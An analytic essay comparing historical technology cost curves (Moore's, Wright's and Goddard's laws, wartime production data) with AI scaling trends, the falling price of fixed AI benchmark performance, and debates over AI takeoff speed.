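# Exponential technology trends and AI scaling trends: what the comparison shows about the pace of progress

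## The two kinds of trend and the arguments that connect them

Exponential technology trends are long records in which some measure of a technology, usually price or performance, changes by about the same percentage every year. Computer chips are the best-known case; people also cite solar panels and DNA sequencing. AI scaling trends are newer records of the computing power, data and methods that developers put into AI models, and of what the resulting models can do. Both kinds of record often look like straight lines on the same kind of graph, so people use the older ones to forecast AI. Some argue that AI will keep improving at its present rate, some that it will improve without sudden jumps, and some that it will start to improve itself and quickly far surpass human ability.

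### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in each equal period, so its doubling time stays constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 4 after four years, 32 after ten and 1,024 after twenty. It grows by about 41% a year throughout, but it adds 512 in the last two years, as much as it had reached after the first eighteen.

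The early part of an exponential curve is too close to zero to see on an ordinary graph. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) explains that quantities with fixed doubling times follow straight lines on this scale. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time, which in years equals ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A quantity that grows fivefold a year doubles every 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The scale also makes forecasts look more accurate than they are, since a point only slightly off the line may differ from it by a factor of two.

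### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), the article behind Moore's law. He explained that putting more components on a circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also leaves more circuits defective. In any given year, therefore, some number of components per circuit gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

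Moore based his forecast on thin evidence, a line drawn through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years in 1975, with newer data that included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Moore's law today usually refers to this revised version, in which the number of transistors per chip doubles about every two years. The museum calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy because engineers across the industry took it as their target.

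Transistor counts mean nothing for solar panels or beer. To compare technologies, researchers restate the law in terms of unit cost, a step that *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes as a generalization of Moore's law. Unit cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = c0·exp(−mt)

Here c0 is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, m is the rate of decline, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Moore's forecast of a tenfold fall in five years corresponds to m = 0.46, a drop of 37% a year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied a version of this law with random shocks to 53 technologies and stressed that the rate differs between technologies.

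Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published it in 1936 after years of studying what airplanes cost to build. His original claim, as Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, sets it out, concerned labor hours per airplane, averaged over every airplane built so far. That average falls by a fixed percentage each time the number built doubles. Later writers usually apply the rule to the cost of the latest unit and call the result an experience curve:

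cost = a·Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets the steepness. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). For example, the five B-17 bombers that Boeing's Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, fitted the formula to these data and obtained b = 0.472, which means 27.9% fewer hours per doubling.

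Under Moore's law cost depends only on time, while under Wright's law it depends on cumulative production. It is seldom possible to tell the laws apart from past data. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's formula becomes a·exp(−bgt), which is Moore's law with m = bg. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found roughly exponential growth of production in almost all of the 62 technologies they examined. A steady exponential fall in cost is therefore compatible with either law, and their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes.

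### What goes into an AI model

Developers train an AI model on data, which consist of text, images and other examples. A computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Better methods and better data raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A model trained with ten times the operations of its predecessor, using methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

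These inputs are growing much faster than most older technologies ever improved. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models (the most capable at a given date) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But the dashboard also shows the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by only 49% a year since 2023. The compute trend tracks an input that developers buy more of each year, at growing expense, so it isn't directly comparable with Moore's and Wright's laws, which describe falling costs.

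A scaling law connects inputs to results. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes, measure how badly each one predicts data that it did not train on, and fit a formula such as

error = E + k·C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and k and α come from the fit. Similar formulas take data or model size in place of compute. Apart from the floor, this is the shape of Wright's law, with compute where cumulative production stood. If α were 0.05, each doubling of compute would remove 3.4% of the error above the floor. The formula contains no dates. How fast the error falls per year depends on how fast developers add compute, and how much a lower error is worth to a user is a separate matter again.

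### Takeoff and hyperbolic growth

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

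A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be much faster than present growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the current doubling time of world output as about 25 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, looked for exceptions to the same pattern in economic history, meaning times when output doubled in n years without first having doubled over 4n years. He found one apparent case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a less certain one around the beginning of agriculture, where the estimates are sparse.

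A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity, which is a sudden jump that puts a measure many years ahead of its earlier trend. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

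Arguments for takeoff often rest on hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, compares this with exponential growth. In exponential growth, the yearly increase is N/T, which is proportional to the quantity N. In hyperbolic growth, it is N²/C, which is proportional to the square of N. T and C are constants. Hyperbolic growth then follows N = C/(ts − t), which becomes infinite at the date ts. The table compares two quantities that both start at 1 and reach 2 in year 8.

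| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Length of the latest hyperbolic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 years |
| 12 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 years |
| 14 | 3.4 | 8 | 2 years |
| 15 | 3.7 | 16 | 1 year |
| 15.5 | 3.8 | 32 | 6 months |
| 16 | 4 | infinite | – |

In year 4 the exponential quantity is 1.41 and the hyperbolic one is 1.33, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. Later the hyperbola curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. Such runaway growth can still meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, as it does here, because a four-year doubling ends in year 12, before the first one-year doubling begins in year 14.

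No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend must eventually break down. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and extrapolated it to infinity on 13 November 2026, his birthday. The date was a joke, but the curve fitted the data well. With current data, Yakovenko finds that population followed a hyperbola from 1700 to 2000 that would have reached infinity in 2030, but then fell below it; in 2023 the world had 8.06 billion people. The slowdown was visible earlier in the percentage growth rate, which peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman points to a change in the feedback behind the curve, saying that new ideas once led to more people but in the last century raised living standards while women had fewer children.

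### Three conclusions from one comparison

The simplest conclusion people draw from the older technologies is that the AI trend will continue. Epoch AI, for example, writes on its dashboard that the trends in training compute, training cost and data-center power "appear set to continue through 2030." The past curve alone cannot establish this, because growth toward a ceiling also looks exponential at first. On a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the percentage growth rate is still 99% of its initial value when the quantity reaches 1% of its ceiling, and 90% when it reaches 10%. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* cites earlier work that found even the transistor record compatible with such curves.

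A long exponential may also consist of many S-curves, with each new method taking over as the last one flattens. The writer Gwern, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, argues that progress stops if the next S-curve fails to arrive. Supporting a claim that a trend will continue therefore requires knowing what drives it, whether the money, chips, electricity and data behind it can last, and how far off similar extrapolations have been. Trends do sometimes bend. For example, Epoch AI estimates that growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

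Christiano instead concludes that progress will probably come without jumps. He argues that whoever can build something today could have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would have been nearly as useful. The relevant evidence is how often past technologies jumped. Yearly averages are too coarse to show this. Chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year on average, but it was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

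The choice of measure matters even more, because a smooth exponential in one quantity can coincide with an abrupt change in another that people care about more. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the growth rate is the same in both years.

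The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in a long debate on this point, uses Moore's law to argue that progress will accelerate into a takeoff. In a partly hypothetical exchange with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected the law to hold even after superintelligent machines arrived, Yudkowsky imagined researchers who think a million times faster than humans and so live through a year of thought in 31 seconds. He argued that their next generation of chips would take less than the usual year and a half, because the old doubling time reflected the amount of intelligence that people applied to the problem. Dividing a year and a half by a million gives 47 seconds, although other inputs would become the bottleneck long before the doubling time became that short.

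This argument depends on evidence about research, which price curves don't provide. Decades of steady improvement under human researchers don't show what happens when the researchers themselves improve. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, faster or smarter researchers may only keep progress steady. Growth accelerates only if their gains outrun the added difficulty. The key quantity is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

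Strictly speaking, continuation and takeoff exclude each other, because continuation means growth at a constant percentage rate and takeoff means that the rate rises. Smooth growth is compatible with both. The hyperbola in the table has no jump before year 16, and Christiano himself expects AI that helps build better AI to lead to runaway growth, with weaker helpers arriving first. A straight line on a logarithmic graph is equally consistent with a later plateau, jump or upward bend.

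The tests are best done in order, because the later ones use the results of the earlier ones. The first step is to find quantities that can fairly be compared on one graph, and the second is to identify what caused the older cost curves. The next two are to estimate how much spending, hardware, data and algorithms each contribute to AI, and to determine how those inputs relate to what models can do. One can then test continuation by extrapolating with an error range, smoothness by checking the record for jumps, and finally takeoff by measuring how much the results of AI research speed up further AI research.

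## Choosing quantities that can be compared: the price of AI against other technologies

Comparing AI with older technologies requires curves that measure the same kind of thing. Solar panel makers quote dollars per watt, and Moore's original argument concerned the cost of a component, both of which are prices of a fixed unit. Training compute is more like a panel maker's spending on factories. Record scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) measure output, but they have no natural unit, and developers may pay any amount to reach them. The closest match to dollars per watt is the price of fixed performance, meaning the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score.

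### Record scores and fixed scores

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The top score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. But the index's units are arbitrary. Replacing each score with 2^(score/14) would keep the models in the same order and make the top score grow exponentially, doubling every year. Dollars per watt can't be rescaled this way, because a buyer who pays half as much per watt spends half as much on the same number of watts.

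Record scores also hide changes in spending. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues mention in *The Price of Progress* (2026) that OpenAI paid about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles. They also found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, rose only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the exam constant. The effect was much smaller on a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark.

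METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, describes each model by a curve s(x), its score when the user spends x. Most evaluations fix x and report the score. The price of fixed performance is instead the smallest x at which the score reaches a target. If each new generation of models reached every score at, say, a tenth of the old cost, this price would capture all of the progress. METR sees some reason to doubt that pattern, because newer models also reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached however much the user spent. Such a score has no earlier price for comparison, so its price series starts only when some model first reaches it.

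The analogy with solar panels weakens here because enough cheap panels make a power station, but many cheap answers from a weak model may never include the solution to a hard problem. A price series therefore measures how quickly an existing capability gets cheaper, not how soon a new one will arrive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

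### Epoch AI's estimate

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, applies the fixed-score measure to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark, Roodman and Emberson look for the cheapest way to reach a given score at successive dates, comparing different models, amounts of reasoning and limits on tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge. The resulting cost per question includes the extra tokens that a reasoning model uses as well as the price of each token. From 2023 on, the price of a given score fell by an average of 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year.

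Prices fell faster on mathematics than on game-based puzzles, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study. They fell by 50–52% per quarter on mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold a year, and by 39–43% per quarter on the puzzles, or 7- to 10-fold a year. Coarser evidence suggests a similar average pace back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

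In their main example, the price fell much faster than average. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, by their dating, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, which they calculate as a 725-fold fall. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time.

Two details make it hard to calculate an annual rate from this example. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI's index dates it to 16 April. The January date is probably that of the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) also announced an 80% cut in Luna's price on 30 July 2026, soon after its launch. If the $0.0004 is the reduced price, that cut accounts for a factor of five, and the price had fallen about 145-fold by Luna's launch.

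### Comparing rates of decline

Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. It would be natural to divide 13 by 4 and conclude that sequencing became 3.25 times cheaper each year. But the multiples are ratios of logarithms. Sequencing became about 1.9 times cheaper each year, and

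ln 13 / ln 1.9 = 2.56 / 0.64 = 4.

The price of AI fell 1.9-fold, or about 47%, in a quarter. "Four times faster" means that the price of sequencing took a year to fall by the same factor. Logarithms are the right choice for this comparison because their ratio stays the same over any period, whereas a ratio of fold-changes grows with time. At these rates, the ratio of fold-changes is about 7 after one year and about 15,000 after five years, when AI is 371,000 times cheaper and sequencing is 25 times cheaper.

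The table works back from the rounded multiples to yearly rates. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* supplies most of the periods.

| Technology | Period | AI's rate as a multiple | Price fall per year | Time to become 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | since 2023 | 1 | 13-fold (92%) | 1.8 years |
| DNA sequencing | just over 20 years | 4 | 1.9-fold (47%) | 7 years |
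| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 1.5-fold (35%) | 11 years |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 1.15-fold (13%) | 32 years |
| Electricity | the century to 1973 | 54 | 1.05-fold (5%) | 97 years |

The computing series ends in 2001, which matters less than it might seem because AI chips' performance per dollar has recently improved by 49% a year, almost exactly the pace up to 2001. The difference in length is a more serious weakness. The older series average fast and slow periods over decades, while the detailed AI record covers about three years. Tom's Hardware notes that Epoch AI used extrapolation and outside research to extend its AI curve to years before 2023.

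### How the threshold and the window change the rate

The price of a given score falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Roodman and Bye report that it falls 66% per quarter (75-fold a year) when a model has just reached the score, and 32% per quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. On the logarithmic measure they use to compare technologies, the pace drops by nearly two-thirds, though they describe it as half as fast, which is true of the percentages. On the same measure, the price of a new score falls almost seven times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did, and the price of a two-year-old score falls 2.4 times as fast.

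One explanation they offer is that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up. The high starting price probably contributes too, since the first model to reach a high score is often an expensive flagship that wasn't designed to reach it cheaply. Either way, the 13-fold average depends on the mix of new and old scores in the sample. When the price of a single score is plotted over several years, the line flattens even on a logarithmic scale.

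An earlier estimate shows how much the result depends on the score chosen. In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price per million tokens of reaching given scores on six benchmarks and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on the same exam, and is based on only four models from May to December 2024. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in those seven months, and the annual figure assumes that it would have kept falling at the same pace for another five. At the slow end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from $2.00 to $0.07 in 19 months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls all came in the latest year of data and might not persist.

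Gundlach and colleagues arrived at lower numbers with more models. They took archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark, and fitted

log(price) = β0 + β1·(performance) + β2·t

where t is time, performance is a transformed benchmark score, and β2 gives the change in price at constant performance. They kept only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. The fall came out at 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5, and at 11.7-fold on problems modeled on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it rested on 13 data points and the interval included a price rise. When they ran the GPQA Diamond regression on every model in the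 data, the fall was 3.8-fold.

They give three reasons for the gap with Epoch AI's 2025 figures. Counting tokens makes reasoning models look more expensive, since they can cost a lot per answer even when they are cheap per token. The period they study leaves out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. But in their data, too, the rate of decline depends on the threshold. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

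A statistical agency's price index would have to cover the whole market, not just its cheapest part. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds such an index from posted prices between January 2025 and July 2026. It combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model, then estimates how the typical price at a given capability changed from month to month. It finds that this price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Following each model's own price would have shown a fall of only 7%, because developers rarely reprice old models and most of the improvement arrives with new ones. All of the decline came in 2025, and there was none between January and July 2026.

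A 40% fall in price is a 1.7-fold reduction, a little slower than DNA sequencing and a little faster than computing. Covering the whole market explains only part of the gap from Epoch AI's 13-fold figure. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price per token still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Prices per token don't include any saving from models that need fewer tokens per answer, and Zhu points out that the periods and thresholds also differ.

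| Estimate | Price fall per year | Speed relative to DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025, fastest series | 900-fold | 10.6 |
| Roodman and Bye, score just reached | 75-fold | 6.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest score band | 31-fold | 5.4 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 4 |
| Epoch AI, 2025, slowest series | 9-fold | 3.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.6 |
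| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 2.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest score band | 1.7-fold | 0.8 |
| Zhu, whole market | 1.7-fold | 0.8 |

For scores that models reached only recently, the price of AI has fallen faster than that of any of the four older technologies, and this holds despite the disagreements among these studies. For weak models, or for the market as a whole, the rate is close to that of computing or DNA sequencing. Readers can interpret a single figure only if they know which score it refers to, how long ago a model first reached that score, and whether the price is per token or per answer.

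### Price, cost and finished work

A price is a cost multiplied by a markup, so it can fall without any technical progress. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%, but the developer-forum post *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* lists only a 20% reduction in serving costs and an improvement of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens. If these gains multiply, the cost of an answer fell by about 30%. The rest of the price cut must come from savings that the post doesn't list or from a lower markup, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to growing pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

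Open-weight models offer a partial check on how much of the fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins. Their developers publish the models' internal numbers, so any company with suitable chips can sell access, and competition should keep the price near the cost of running them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score among the best-value open models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics problems, compared with 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold among all best-value models. Shrinking margins may therefore explain little of the fall on GPQA Diamond and a good deal of it on the mathematics problems, although the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers attribute about threefold a year of the remaining fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware.

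Shrinking margins can also explain only a limited part of the fall in price, because a markup can disappear only once. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, which would correspond to a tenfold markup if the open price equaled cost and the models were otherwise alike. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 2,200-fold in three years. If a tenfold markup had vanished over those years, cost would still have fallen about 220-fold, or sixfold a year, which is almost three times as fast as DNA sequencing.

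Developers' losses raise the opposite worry, that they charge less than their costs. Nils Lehr made this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, arguing that investors subsidize AI users far more than buyers of earlier technologies were ever subsidized, and that the curve would look much flatter with the losses added back. A steady subsidy wouldn't have this effect, because if a company always charges half its cost, its price falls at the same rate as the cost. For subsidies alone to produce a 13-fold yearly fall, sellers would have to charge a thirteenth of their cost after one year and a 169th after two. A growing subsidy could still exaggerate the trend, and nobody outside the companies can measure the subsidy well. Some of the losses also come from training the next frontier model, and the rising cost of that training doesn't appear in the price of reaching an old score.

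Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. A developer can train a small model on material that resembles a popular test, and a search for the cheapest model above a threshold tends to select the models whose scores most overstate their ability. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge the practice as "benchmark-maxxing", according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, which argues that it can't explain the whole decline in price.

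In Zhu's audit, six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but the estimated annual price decline shrank from 40% to 29% in the main version of the index, and from 59% to 32% in the version that treats capability scores as exact. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still exaggerate the gaps between them, and the estimated price of fixed performance depends on those gaps.

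The last objection is that a benchmark answer isn't finished work. One measure that METR reviews, the cost-of-pass, partly accounts for this by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If a model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each correct answer costs $2, provided that someone can recognize correct answers for free, which is usually not possible in real work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye, writing as Mira, pointed out that a business also pays for retries, the surrounding software, automatic checks and the person who signs off on the result. Mira expected the price of checked work to fall far more slowly than 13-fold a year.

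There is little evidence on this point. Zhu's estimates of the price per completed task show no clear decline, but they rely on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's price frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure. Older technologies have a similar gap between the price of a component and the price of the product, since a battery is only one part of an electric car. Comparing component prices is fair if the comparison isn't used to forecast the price of the finished product. Suppose a market analysis requires $10 of AI use and $10 of a professional's time to check it. After a year of 13-fold decline, the AI use costs 77 cents and the whole analysis costs $10.77, a fall of 46%. After two years the analysis costs $10.06, and almost all further savings must come from cheaper checking.

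## Finding what drives a cost curve: time, production or research effort

A past fall in price supports a forecast only if its cause will continue. If solar panels became cheaper because science and industry in general advanced each year, their price would keep falling whatever panel makers did. If panels became cheaper because makers kept producing more of them, the fall would slow once production leveled off. If growing research budgets were responsible, it would slow once the budgets stopped growing. All three explanations can fit the same past prices. Governments face this problem when they subsidize a young industry to move it along its experience curve, because the subsidy works only if production itself lowers costs.

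### Sahal's result

Exponential growth in cumulative production turns Wright's law into Moore's law. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that it also turns Moore's law into Wright's, as Nagy and colleagues recount. The derivation starts from two separate trends, one for cost and one for cumulative production:

cost = c0·exp(−mt)

Q = Q0·exp(gt)

Here Q0 is cumulative production at the start. Solving the production equation for time gives

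t = ln(Q/Q0)/g

and putting this into the cost equation gives

cost = c0·exp(−(m/g)·ln(Q/Q0)) = c0·(Q/Q0)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g. Cost seems to depend on production, although no step in the derivation requires either to influence the other.

If a product's cost falls 10% a year while its cumulative production grows 25% a year, then m = 0.105, g = 0.223 and b = 0.105/0.223 = 0.472. Cumulative production doubles every 3.1 years, and cost falls by 27.9% in that time. Mishina found the same exponent and learning rate for the B-17 bomber. An analyst who plotted cost against production would see a textbook experience curve even if production had no effect on cost.

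Economies of scale are another possible driver. In 1982 Goddard proposed that unit cost depends on how much an industry makes per year, because a bigger factory spreads its fixed costs over more units. His formula is Wright's law with annual production in place of cumulative production. When annual production grows exponentially, cumulative production grows at the same rate, so Goddard's law fits the example with the same exponent of 0.472. The table shows the change in cost over the next ten years under each of the three laws, first with production on its trend and then with production off it.

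| Annual production over the next ten years | Moore (time) | Wright (cumulative production) | Goddard (annual production) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 25% a year | −65% | −65% | −65% |
| Stays at its present level | −65% | −40% | 0% |
| Halves at once and stays there | −65% | −28% | +39% |
| Grows 50% a year | −65% | −81% | −85% |

Random ups and downs in production help less than one would expect in separating the effect of production from that of time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, added noise to Sahal's derivation, extending the error formula that Farmer and Lafond had derived for trends in time. They found that an analyst can estimate Wright's exponent precisely only if the growth rate of cumulative production varies a lot. It rarely does, because cumulative production is a running total, and one bad year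 barely changes a total built up over twenty years.

They also mention research suggesting that production is not the only cause. Funk and Magee noted large improvements in technologies for which makers had hardly any production experience. Magee and colleagues found fields in which costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents per year, did not grow exponentially.

### Testing the laws on 62 technologies

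The laws can still be compared by how well they would have forecast costs. Nagy and colleagues did this using yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from chemicals and computer hardware to energy and beer. They included every technology for which they could find at least ten years of unbroken data on a consistent unit, and the longest series covers 39 years. They compared six formulas: the laws of Moore, Wright and Goddard; Wright's law with a one-year lag; Nordhaus's formula, which combines time with cumulative production; and the formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which combines cumulative with annual production.

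The researchers tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting a past that is already known. For each technology, they chose a year, fitted each formula only to the data before it, and forecast the cost in each later year. They then compared the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so that a forecast of twice the actual cost counted as much as a forecast of half. Repeating this for every possible starting year showed how each formula's errors grew as the forecasts went further ahead.

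Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did significantly worse at short range, which suggests that cumulative production carries information that annual production lacks. The gap was small, though, so economies of scale probably matter too. Of the two combined formulas, Nordhaus's fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The other lost accuracy at long range. They attributed both problems to overfitting, because the extra parameter let the formulas fit noise in the data.

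The narrow win for Wright's law is weak evidence that production causes costs to fall. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws. The test also used actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

Nagy and colleagues also checked Sahal's result. For each technology, they estimated b from cost and production, and separately calculated m/g from the trends of each over time. The two values were nearly equal. One would therefore expect steadily growing production to lead to the near-tie between Moore's and Wright's laws, whichever law is true. The researchers wrote that their database had too few cases of production not growing exponentially to separate the laws.

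### The Second World War as an experiment

American military production during the Second World War provides such cases. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) note in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that US defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Output of many weapons climbed steeply, leveled off and then dropped as the needs of the armed forces changed. Those needs largely determined orders. A board that the War Department appointed in 1943 wrote of procurement that "the criterion is not low costs but victory." In an ordinary market, lower costs also raise demand and so production.

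Ford began producing the M-20 armored car in May 1943. Output reached 400 cars a month by September, dropped sharply by the spring of 1944 and never returned to its peak, but the hours of labor per car fell throughout. This counts against Goddard's law, under which cost should have risen when output dropped. It is compatible with Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of cars built. That total could only grow, and the hours per car lie close to a straight line when plotted against it on logarithmic scales.

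To estimate how much time and experience each contributed, Lafond and colleagues combined Moore's and Wright's laws:

cost = c0·Q^(−b)·exp(−at)

Here a is the rate at which cost would fall if experience (cumulative production) stood still. If experience grows at a steady rate g, cost falls at a rate of a + bg, and an analyst who ignores time will measure an exponent of b + a/g. The example's exponent of 0.472 could come from a true b of 0.236 and a time trend of about 5% a year, or from any other a and b that give the same b + a/g. In the wartime data, g changed from month to month, so regressions of monthly changes in cost on monthly changes in experience could estimate a and b separately.

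The researchers used three datasets. The largest contains monthly labor hours for 152 products, mostly aircraft. The second gives the unit cost of 523 military products, once early in the war and once late. The third contains price indices for branches of the War Department, seven of which entered the main regression.

| Data | Average fall per month | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
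|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours, 152 products | about 6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), attributes the fall in costs to experience and to progress from elsewhere in "roughly similar proportions". Annual production had little effect once the regressions controlled for experience and time. If the split were even for the product in the example, ten years of constant production would lower its cost by 54%, compared with 65% under Moore's law and 40% under Wright's law.

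The split between time and experience is approximate. The two were still highly correlated in wartime (0.59 to 0.86), though less than in an earlier study of the chemical industry (above 0.9). In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers let each branch have its own time trend. They also had to estimate how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war. Other plausible estimates usually gave time a larger share, up to about 70%.

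Individual products also differed widely. The B-17 plant's records yield a clean experience curve, but Mishina used them to show that productivity stopped improving when the plant scaled down production, and therefore rejected cumulative production as the cause. Lafond and colleagues report that this finding doesn't hold across their data, but it is still a reason not to apply the average split to any one product.

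The labels "experience" and "time" also each cover several causes. "Experience" includes anything that grows along with the production of a particular product, such as workers' practice, better tooling and research on that product. "Time" includes everything that improved at a common rate across products. In the labor data, the time trend alone is a fall of about 23% a year, which is too fast to be ordinary technical progress and probably reflects wartime investment in machinery. Thompson's earlier study of the Liberty cargo ships found that most of the gain in output per worker came from additional machinery rather than practice.

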